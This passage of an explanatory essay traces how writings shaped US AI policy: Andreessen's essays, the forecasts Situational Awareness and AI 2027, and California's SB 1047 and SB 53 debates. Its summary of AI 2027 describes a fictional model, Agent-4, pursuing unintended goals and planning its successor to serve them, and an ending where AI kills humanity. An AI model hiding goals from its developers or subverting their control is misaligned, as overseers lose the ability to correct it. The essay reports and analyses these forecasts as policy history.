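The essays' clearest effect was on Andreessen's own firm. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* repeats his account of idealists and opportunists and describes their combined influence as "exactly why we built our policy and political program". This is the firm's own version of events, and it flatters a founder. But if it is even partly true, the first essay influenced policy indirectly, by helping to justify the spending and lobbying that followed. The essays also let investors, start-up founders and Republican politicians oppose AI rules together on the grounds that regulation protects big companies, which sounds more respectable than objecting to the cost.

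Money and appointments explain a16z's access to officials better than Andreessen's essays do. Anyone could read his arguments, but few of his readers could help staff an administration. Google and OpenAI asked for federal limits on state laws without publishing a manifesto, and the December order benefited them as much as it did a16z. The administration also departed from his programme. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two advanced models, which is hard to reconcile with letting companies build as fast as they can.

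Internal records would help to separate the influence of the essays from that of the firm's access. An early draft that quoted the essays, by an official with no ties to the firm, would be evidence that the writing mattered. If the same passages first appeared after a meeting with a16z or a donation, access would be the more likely cause. The public can't request this administration's presidential records until 2034 at the earliest. Until then, the best test is a policy that the firm wanted and the rest of Trump's coalition opposed. *The Little Tech Agenda* called for more high-skilled immigration, and the firm was well placed to press for it, but in September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new visas for skilled workers.

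## Two long forecasts, Situational Awareness and AI 2027, and their readers in Washington

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo both left OpenAI in the spring of 2024. Neither had Andreessen's fortune or his friends in government. Each then published a long forecast, Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness and Kokotajlo's AI 2027, in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people within a few years. Vice President Vance said he had read AI 2027, and a congressional commission proposed something like the government project that Situational Awareness had predicted. But no US law or order is known to be based on either forecast. The best-documented effect was on investment. Aschenbrenner set up a fund named after his essay, and it held $45 billion at its peak.

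### How Situational Awareness arrives at a government project

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. In his telling, reported in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, it was for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company treated as a leak. Two months later he published 165 pages on the next decade of AI. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, measures progress in orders of magnitude, each of which is a tenfold increase, and adds up three trends:

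- Computing power. The computation used to train the best models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold.
- Better algorithms. These let developers get the same result from less computation, and had contributed about as much again.
- "Unhobbling", which means removing limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. Developers can let it reason step by step, use other software, or work on a task for days instead of answering at once.

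Together, the first two trends give about a tenfold increase a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. Aschenbrenner's best guess was higher, around 100,000-fold. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size would produce something like an AI researcher, and so called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

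The weakest step in Situational Awareness is the conversion of computation into school years. Trends in computing are measurable, but a model that passes school-leaving exams may still be unable to do a summer job that a school-leaver could do. Aschenbrenner expected "unhobbling", his term for changes such as giving models tools so that they can use more of their abilities, to close most of that gap.

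Much of the rest of the essay depends on this jump. Once AI could do AI research, labs could run hundreds of millions of copies and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. By 2030 a single training cluster might cost over $1 trillion and need more than a fifth of US electricity production. Situational Awareness also argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but that the labs guarded their secrets so poorly that China could steal them.

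Aschenbrenner concluded that no start-up could handle superintelligence and that the US government would eventually realise this. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, with Congress paying for chips and power plants and the leading researchers moving to a secure site. He thought the labs might survive as something like defence contractors.

He presented this project as both inevitable and the only responsible way to build superintelligence. A government could therefore do what he described without having been persuaded by him. He also drew on other people's ideas. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) called the essay a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley, but said it relied on plenty of speculation.

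### AI 2027, month by month

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, turned a similar forecast into a story, which they published on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo had started a small research group, the AI Futures Project, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's draft to make it more readable. The main events are:

- 2025: Clumsy AI agents go on sale. OpenBrain, an invented American lab, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research.
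- Early 2026: AI assistants make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would be without them.
- February 2027: China steals OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2.
- March 2027: Agent-3 is better than the best human programmers, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it.
- September 2027: Agent-4 is better than human AI researchers. It also has goals its developers didn't intend, and it plans to design its successor to serve them.
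- October 2027: Someone leaks the evidence to the press. A small committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to go on using Agent-4.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because it fears losing the small lead over China. Everyone comes to trust the next model, and in 2030 AI kills humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and switches to models whose reasoning people can read. The president uses emergency powers to transfer rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. Humanity survives, but a handful of people hold enormous power.

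The dates in AI 2027 came from forecasting models that the team published with the story. One estimated when AI would outperform the best programmers. It relied partly on data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person, and this "time horizon" had been doubling every few months. A second model estimated how much such an AI would speed up research, and forecast superintelligence within about a year of automated coding.

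The forecast depended heavily on the team's assumption that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months and the next takes 4.5, infinitely many doublings take only 50 months in total, so the model reaches an infinite time horizon in about four years however capable AI is at the start. A physicist who blogs as titotal criticised this assumption in June 2025 and found that a curve the team had shared didn't match its own model. The team later admitted the graphing error. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also conceded "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method, one being that it's unclear what horizon would amount to full automation of coding.

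A story as detailed as *AI 2027* is unlikely to come true exactly. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said they had wanted it to be as plausible as that level of detail allowed. Its pace was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By the time they published, they still thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining this in November 2025, but by then the title had probably given many readers more confidence in 2027 than the forecasters had themselves.

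### Who read them

The clearest evidence that a senior official read either text comes from Vance. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast, in an episode titled *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Vance appeared on the same podcast within days and said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," according to the exchange reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI #117*. Douthat hadn't asked whether Vance had read it, and Vance had little to gain by saying so.

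Vance did not sound persuaded, however. He expected the economic effects of AI to come fairly slowly and hoped that truck drivers would keep their jobs and get more sleep. He worried most about teenagers forming relationships with chatbots. Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

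Vance's tone had still changed slightly. In February he had told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and now he was treating a pause as an open question. Two months later the administration published its Action Plan, which had "Winning the Race" in its title and proposed no pause. His reading may have affected how he talked about loss of control, but no known rule changed because of it.

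*Situational Awareness* also reached people close to power. Ivanka Trump, who held no office then or later, recommended it on social media in September 2024. The evidence of influence on Congress is weaker. Members who talk about superintelligence or a race with China may have got the idea from either forecast, but they could equally have got it from a lab executive or a newspaper. No bill is known to draw on either forecast, whereas Sanders's data-centre bill names the open letters it draws on.

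The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came closest to Aschenbrenner's prediction. Its annual report of 19 November 2024 made 32 recommendations, the first of which was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, the commission also proposed a role for the Pentagon in the project.

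The essay could have influenced the proposal, since it had appeared five months earlier and repeatedly compared AI to the atomic bomb. But people had compared AI with the Manhattan Project for years, and a commission created to study competition with China could have recommended competing with it without the essay. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended the proposal by saying that countries which exploit new technology first often shift the balance of power. The commission also left out the most distinctive part of Aschenbrenner's version, a government chain of command over the people building superintelligence, and instead wanted long-term contracts for AI and cloud companies. A commissioner's account of where the idea came from would be much better evidence than the shared metaphor.

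Congress has not funded the programme. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, and his order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the mission's purpose is to use AI, government data and supercomputers for scientific research, not to win a race to AGI.

### What the essay did for its author's fund

Investors responded more clearly than officials did. Aschenbrenner opened a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, in July 2024. He had no experience managing money, so the essay and the reputation it brought him are the most likely reasons investors trusted him with so much.

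*How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reports that the fund had gained more than 1,000% before semiconductor shares fell in July 2026. It had borrowed heavily to enlarge its bets, and its lenders wanted money back. Aschenbrenner had to sell the fund's leveraged shares at a discount to Citadel, a much larger investment firm, which left the fund with about $10 billion. By 19 November it managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private companies, including a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $5 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. Aschenbrenner was discussing borrowing again and raising more money in 2027.

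The crash is poor evidence against the essay's forecasts, because a fund that borrows several times its own capital can be ruined by one bad month even if it is right about the technology. It is also unclear how much the fund sped up AI development, since buying listed shares from other investors gives the companies no new money.

The conflict of interest is more serious. An essay predicting that governments and companies will spend trillions on chips and electricity also advertises the shares of the companies that sell them, and The New Atlantis points out that Aschenbrenner launched the fund alongside the essay. In his defence, he disclosed the investment firm on the essay's website, and betting on his own forecast suggests he believed it. But a fund manager has reasons to keep quiet if he changes his mind, and the Anthropic stake gives him a direct interest in how governments treat that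 lab. The *AI 2027* team has a looser connection to Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists Jonas Vollmer as a team member, and his venture capital firm invested early in the lab.

### How the forecasts have held up

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), members of the *AI 2027* team, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, when more data came in. By contrast, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) had all underestimated progress. Only company leaders had mostly overestimated it, and they did so slightly.

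The table compares some forecasts from the two texts with events up to early December 2026. SWE-bench Verified tests how well AI can fix real software problems.

| Text | Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Models will learn to think for much longer before answering | OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 | Right |
| *Situational Awareness* | On a simple extrapolation, one big company earns $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that rate by July 2026, by Todd's count | Close, but it took two companies |
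| *Situational Awareness* | Secrecy makes it much harder for open-source AI to compete | China's DeepSeek openly released R1, a rival to o1, in January 2025 | Wrong in its first test |
| *Situational Awareness* | A government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | None yet | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too high |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly too low |
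| *AI 2027* | The leading lab is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 | Four months early |
| *AI 2027* | AI speeds up AI progress more and more through 2026 and 2027 | By its authors' estimate, the speed-up in November 2026 was five months ahead of the scenario | Too slow |

The main predictions, AGI and superintelligence by the end of 2027, are still unresolved. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have changed their forecasts twice. Around the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a lab's human software engineers was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, because coding agents had improved faster than expected.

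The larger change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will also arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance. To their credit, they explained each revision openly, but their dates have moved by years within months, so no particular year deserves much confidence.

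In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are now revising their views too quickly. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, and doesn't show that an AI that excels at research will soon excel at everything else, some of which may depend on data that is slow to collect. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, since in a debate described in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave a chance of over 50% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and the researcher Ege Erdil gave around 20%.

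The forecasts' accuracy seems to have mattered little to their standing with officials. Vance read *AI 2027* within about seven weeks of its publication, before events could test much of it, and the commission made its recommendation five months after *Situational Awareness* was published. Critics could, however, use a lull in visible progress against such forecasts. In August 2025, after many users found GPT-5 disappointing, Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" because no rapid take-off had happened, although *AI 2027* didn't predict one until 2027.

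Vance sounded more troubled by September 2026, when he spoke of "spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI. But Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) describes unease about treating AI as a person, which is much closer to what he had said about chatbots in 2025 than to anything in Kokotajlo's forecast.

### Does describing a race encourage one?

Some critics think both texts are wrong about how fast the world can change. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued against Kokotajlo in Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025) that AI is a normal technology. People took decades to reorganise factories around electricity, and hospitals, courts and companies will probably take a long time to reorganise around AI. Kokotajlo answers that a lab can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or courts. If he is right, slow adoption elsewhere gives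 little protection, because AI could become superhuman before most people have used it for anything important.

Another objection is that the forecasts may help bring about what they describe. American officials who read that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world have a reason to hurry. Chinese officials can read the same texts, and each side's hurry then confirms the other's fears. A race leaves less time to make AI safe, a goal that both Situational Awareness and AI 2027 support.

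*Situational Awareness* is more open to this criticism, since one of its chapters is called "The Free World Must Prevail". Aschenbrenner replied that governments would race anyway once they understood what was at stake. He argued that a comfortable American lead would at least let the United States slow down at the most dangerous moment and later offer China a deal to share the peaceful benefits. This assumes that a government with a lead would use it for safety. A government that had just spent trillions of dollars to get ahead might find that very hard.

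Kokotajlo and colleagues anticipated the objection in a footnote. They wrote that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but "we emphatically are not doing this". Some readers still took Vance's answer about China as proof that the spy-thriller plot had distracted from the warning about safety. Others were impressed that a vice president would consider a pause at all. His answer doesn't show which reading is right, because he may have thought the same about China before he read *AI 2027*. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so neither text started the rivalry. At most, they gave a target date to officials who already wanted to win.

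The team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that it recommends. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade spent making AI safe and spreading its power widely. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2027*, by contrast, had been the team's best guess at what would happen next. In their November debate, he and Erdil agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it is going to need a treaty.

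## Researchers on both sides of California's AI safety bills

In 2024 some of the most eminent people in AI argued publicly about SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of very expensive models take precautions against catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then asked one of its best-known critics, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help lead a group of experts on what to do instead. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, whose author had revised it to follow the group's report. There is good evidence that writing influenced these bills, whereas no law is known to rest on *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027*. Most of that evidence concerns the experts' report and a letter in which Anthropic asked for specific amendments. The articles that famous researchers wrote for the public probably mattered less.

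### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. Kohler and Klaus (2024), of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that by passing the bill that August, California's legislature had achieved something Congress had not managed to.

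The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. The drafters probably took the 10^26 threshold from Biden's executive order, which also uses it. A company that adapted someone else's covered model became responsible for the result only if it spent over $10 million on the extra training.

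The bill was concerned with "critical harms", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same amount of harm from an AI acting with little human oversight, if a person doing the same thing would be committing a serious crime
- other harms of similar severity

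Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to run the tests and record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It couldn't release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it would also need a yearly independent audit, and it would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

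The bill required cloud companies to check who was buying enough computing power to train such a model. It also protected whistleblowers, created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, and started the planning of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

Developers had to take reasonable care, and the attorney general could sue those who didn't. If a violation caused death, damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. A court could also award damages or order the company to stop.

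### The researchers' arguments

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Under the bill, developers wouldn't need a licence, would assess their own risks, and wouldn't be liable for a catastrophe if they had taken reasonable care. Large labs had already voluntarily promised to do much of what it required. The professors also answered the threat that companies would leave the state by noting that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever their headquarters were.

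Some investors had dismissed the risks as science fiction. Bengio and colleagues replied that, if so, companies should not object to being accountable for preventing them. But companies could reasonably object even if the danger is imaginary, because audits and lawyers cost money.

The main article against the bill had appeared in *Fortune* a day earlier. In it, Li (2024) made four objections:

- The original developer would be liable for misuse that it couldn't have predicted.
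- A compulsory "kill switch" would make programmers afraid to build on open models, in case somebody deleted them.
- Universities, which depend on open models for teaching and research, would suffer most.
- The $100 million threshold was arbitrary, and the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

Andrew Ng began attacking the bill before its final amendments. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), he argued that legislators should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. He worried that a jury might decide years later that precautions that had seemed sensible weren't "reasonable". He also expected lobbyists to capture the new regulator. In a post reproduced by Fortune (2024), LeCun recommended Ng's argument and wrote that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI". Ng made his case again at the end of August in TIME's *The Problem With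 California's SB 1047* (2024).

Some of these criticisms misdescribed the bill. Its shutdown requirement covered only models the developer still controlled, so nobody would have had to delete copies that others had downloaded. Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, pointed this out nine days after Li's article. Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, added that developers didn't have to predict every use of a model, only to take reasonable precautions against a few extreme ones. Li conceded that academic models were below the threshold.

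The worry about open models still holds after these corrections. A company that publishes a model can't take it back, and the bill prohibited releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk. Meta, where LeCun worked, might have kept its next powerful model private to avoid arguing in court about what was reasonable. Universities would then have had no access to it, even though the bill didn't apply to them. Bengio accepted that developers of open models much more advanced than those of 2024 would find it hard to comply. He thought voters, through their representatives, should decide how much risk to accept in return for openness. So the researchers disagreed partly about what the bill required and partly about the value of openness.

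Authors on both sides had connections that readers might want to know about. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that Li was reportedly developing an AI start-up. The company was World Labs, and Andreessen's firm was one of its investors. According to a note on Bengio's article, Wiener's office helped to arrange it, and the article repeats several points from the joint letter. The exchange was less spontaneous than it looked, though these connections don't make either side's arguments wrong.

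In June 2024, current and former staff of frontier labs, most of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Committee staff in the California State Assembly opened their analysis of SB 1047 by quoting the letter, and explained that the bill would strengthen companies' weak obligations to share what they knew about risks. The letter gave the staff an argument for the bill, but it can't have inspired the bill, which was four months older.

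On 9 September more employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign SB 1047. VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown* describes the public quarrel this set off between Hinton and LeCun, the latest of several. Both had won the Turing Award, so Newsom could have cited a famous scientist for either decision. The sponsors eventually counted over 70 academics and 120 frontier-lab employees as supporters, according to the forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*.

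### What Anthropic and OpenAI wanted

The most effective text of the summer was a seven-page letter that Anthropic (2024) sent to a committee chair on 23 July, offering to support SB 1047 if legislators made the changes it listed. Anthropic objected mainly that the state could punish a company for an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might enforce the wrong ones. It preferred that companies write and publish their own plans, that the state punish them for lying about those plans, and that they share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

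The letter also has a good answer to Li's point about misuse. A developer can train an AI system to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, while a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its product to plan one, so it is fairer to expect the developer to try.

Wiener amended the bill three weeks later. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by a lawyer for one of the sponsors, lists changes that can be set against Anthropic's requests:

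- Adopted: abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, make the quality of a safety plan count in judging reasonable care, remove the penalty of perjury, drop a rule on uniform pricing, and set a $10 million threshold for adapted models.
- Partly adopted: limit enforcement before harm. The attorney general could now seek civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, but could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity.
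- Refused: drop the identity checks on cloud customers, and allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents.

Wiener acknowledged Anthropic as the source, saying in a statement quoted by Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments". TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports that he added that they didn't reflect everything the company wanted. He had some reason to exaggerate Anthropic's role, because a lab's approval made the bill look moderate, but the two documents match on so many details that the company's influence is hard to doubt. Other critics had attacked some of the same provisions, including Ng, who had complained about both perjury and the Frontier Model Division. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety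 bill* (2024) argues that possible misreadings of the text also influenced the final amendment.

Anthropic eventually gave the bill lukewarm support. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August (Anthropic, 2024), Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that he was not certain. He described the new version as halfway between the original and the one Anthropic had proposed.

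OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter with the same date. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that weapons risks were a matter for national security agencies and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. This position was consistent with Altman's 2023 request for federal licensing, and it was also convenient for OpenAI because Congress was nowhere near passing such a law. Amodei agreed that federal rules might be better in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

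### The veto, point by point

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The table compares the reasons given by Newsom (2024) with the published arguments.

| Argument | Who had made it | Newsom's response |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold based on cost and computing power is arbitrary | Li | Agreed. He wanted rules based on actual risk |
| Regulate uses, not the technology | Ng | Largely agreed. The bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data |
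| There is too little evidence for such a law | Members of Congress | Agreed. He asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" |
| The bill would hurt innovation | Li, Ng, LeCun, OpenAI | Partly agreed. He noted that California had 32 of the 50 leading AI companies |
| It would damage open models and universities | Li, Ng, LeCun | Did not mention it |
| Leave this to Washington | OpenAI, members of Congress | Disagreed. A California-only approach "may well be warranted" |
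| Act before a catastrophe happens | Bengio, Hinton, Russell | Agreed |

Newsom did not mention open models, the critics' most prominent concern, in his veto message. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. A bill that covered those models too would have bothered Li and Ng even more, because they had wanted to protect small developers. In his office's response to the veto, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

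In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng wrote "We won!" and thanked the experts and activists who had fought the bill. But lobbying explains the veto at least as well as their opposition does. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had sent Wiener their concerns. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to him that the bill would hinder investment, and the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) led a coalition that asked Newsom to veto it.

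Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also asked for a veto, which OpenAI called a rare step. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) reports that they thought the bill neglected demonstrable harms such as misinformation and deepfakes. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, led them. Her letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, is dated 7 August, one day after Li's article, so she probably formed her opinion without it. After the veto she repeated that rules should rest on "empirical data", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). Newsom's demand for empirical analysis is closer to her letters than to anything in Li's article.

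Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, also opposed the bill, and Fortune (2024) placed her on Li's side. It added that Wiener wanted Pelosi's seat and might have to run against her daughter for it. The state's biggest industry and several leaders of Newsom's own party were therefore asking him for a veto. Li's article gave them a respected scientist to cite, but Newsom would probably have vetoed the bill without it.

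### From the experts' report to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom's government announced that Li and other experts would help it to develop "workable guardrails", as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reported. Li led the work with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li's article, which ended with an offer to work with Wiener on a better law, may have helped her chances. But Newsom had already told state agencies, in his 2023 order on AI, to form a partnership with Stanford and Berkeley, so he might well have chosen Li and Chayes anyway.

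The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It promoted an approach it called "trust, but verify" and didn't endorse any bill, according to a press release from Wiener's office. The experts wanted companies to reveal much more about how they handle risks, and outsiders to be able to check. They took catastrophic risks more seriously than some critics of SB 1047 had, and wrote that evidence of AI helping novices with biological and other weapons had grown since their draft in March.

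Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and its first substantial version contained only whistleblower protection and CalCompute. On 9 July, three weeks after the report, he announced a much longer version. Encode AI (2025), a campaign group that co-sponsored the bill, said the additions would codify the experts' recommendations. Wiener told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that he had written the bill to match their findings (KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

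| The experts' recommendation | What SB 53 requires | Evidence that the report led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose how they manage risks and test models | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | Good. Wiener added this after the report |
| Companies tell the government about serious incidents | They report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Good, for the same reason |
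| The law protects whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on catastrophic risks | Weak. It was already in the bill |
| Outsiders assess the models | Developers only disclose how far they used outside assessors | The law mostly left this out |
| Thresholds use more than one measure and change with the technology | 10^26 operations, plus revenue over $500 million for the strictest duties, with a yearly review | Moderate. SB 1047 also combined two measures and allowed updates |

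SB 53 leaves out most of what made SB 1047 controversial. It has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, no compulsory audits, no identity checks on cloud customers and no Board of Frontier Models. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener ended one post about the new version with "No liability". A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation, a very small sum for a frontier lab. The title of KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes the result fairly well.

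The critics could have claimed much of this as a success. In August 2024, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), who both represented Silicon Valley districts, had told the speaker of the California Assembly that they could support the parts of SB 1047 on CalCompute, whistleblower protection and public reporting. SB 53 contains all three. It is also close to the first half of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, in which companies write their own plans and have to be honest about them, but it leaves out the second half, liability for catastrophes. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and praised it for using disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates".

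### The law in use, New York's version and the federal threat

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic had published its compliance framework in December, and OpenAI, Google and other large developers have published theirs. Much of the content was familiar because the leading labs already had voluntary safety policies, but a company now risks a fine if it doesn't follow its published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework.

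New York's RAISE Act, a related bill sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, passed the legislature in June 2025, before Wiener had expanded SB 53. That version prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after the legislature's leaders agreed to drop the prohibition and rewrite the act along the lines of California's new law. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and added an oversight office in its financial regulator. The act's main duties begin in January 2027.

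Both states' laws are vulnerable to the federal government. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws singles out those that make developers disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment. SB 53 consists largely of disclosure requirements, so Wiener may have made it easier to attack on this ground by leaving liability out of the bill. Congress could also override both laws, although the Senate refused to block state AI laws in July 2025. Some Democrats have favored federal control too. Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy and clean-air rules against Washington, but they thought states should defer to Congress on the subjects SB 1047 covered.

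### Why this trail is easier to follow

California publishes dated copies of every draft of a bill. Anyone can compare what SB 1047 required before and after Anthropic's letter, or compare SB 53 in the spring of 2025 with the version that followed the experts' report. There is no comparable official record for the British summit of 2023 or Trump's orders, although a draft of his December 2025 order leaked the month before he signed it. The authors also wrote to people who could change the bills, and some proposed changes specific enough to copy. Wiener then said publicly whose advice he had taken.

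California might have passed a disclosure law without these texts, since the labs had promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety plans and the European Union was writing similar requirements into its code of practice. The experts' report probably mattered most for Newsom's signature. He had asked for their advice, and vetoing a bill based on it would have been awkward.

Even when a letter and a later bill share a distinctive number, the bill may have taken it from elsewhere. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked for 15 days to report incidents. Wiener refused, but 15 days appeared in SB 53 a year later. The letter may have been the source, but Wiener's staff could also have taken the number from drug regulation, since US drug companies have long had 15 days to report serious unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration.

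## Dario Amodei on chip exports, state laws and government power to block models

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publishes more long essays than any other head of a frontier lab, and his policy requests are specific enough to check whether they were met. On chip exports to China, the Trump administration briefly did what he wanted and then did the opposite. On state AI laws, the Senate voted as he wanted, but mostly because of Republicans who had their own reasons. Two days after he asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, officials used a different law to force Anthropic to withdraw its two best models.

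### From transparency to blocking releases

*Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the benefits of AI. Amodei described "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and able to run as millions of copies, as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 and fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He was also hopeful about mental health, poverty, democracy and work, though less sure about topics further from biology. The essay's main political proposal was that democracies should form a coalition, keep advanced chips from their rivals, and later share the benefits of AI with countries that stopped competing.

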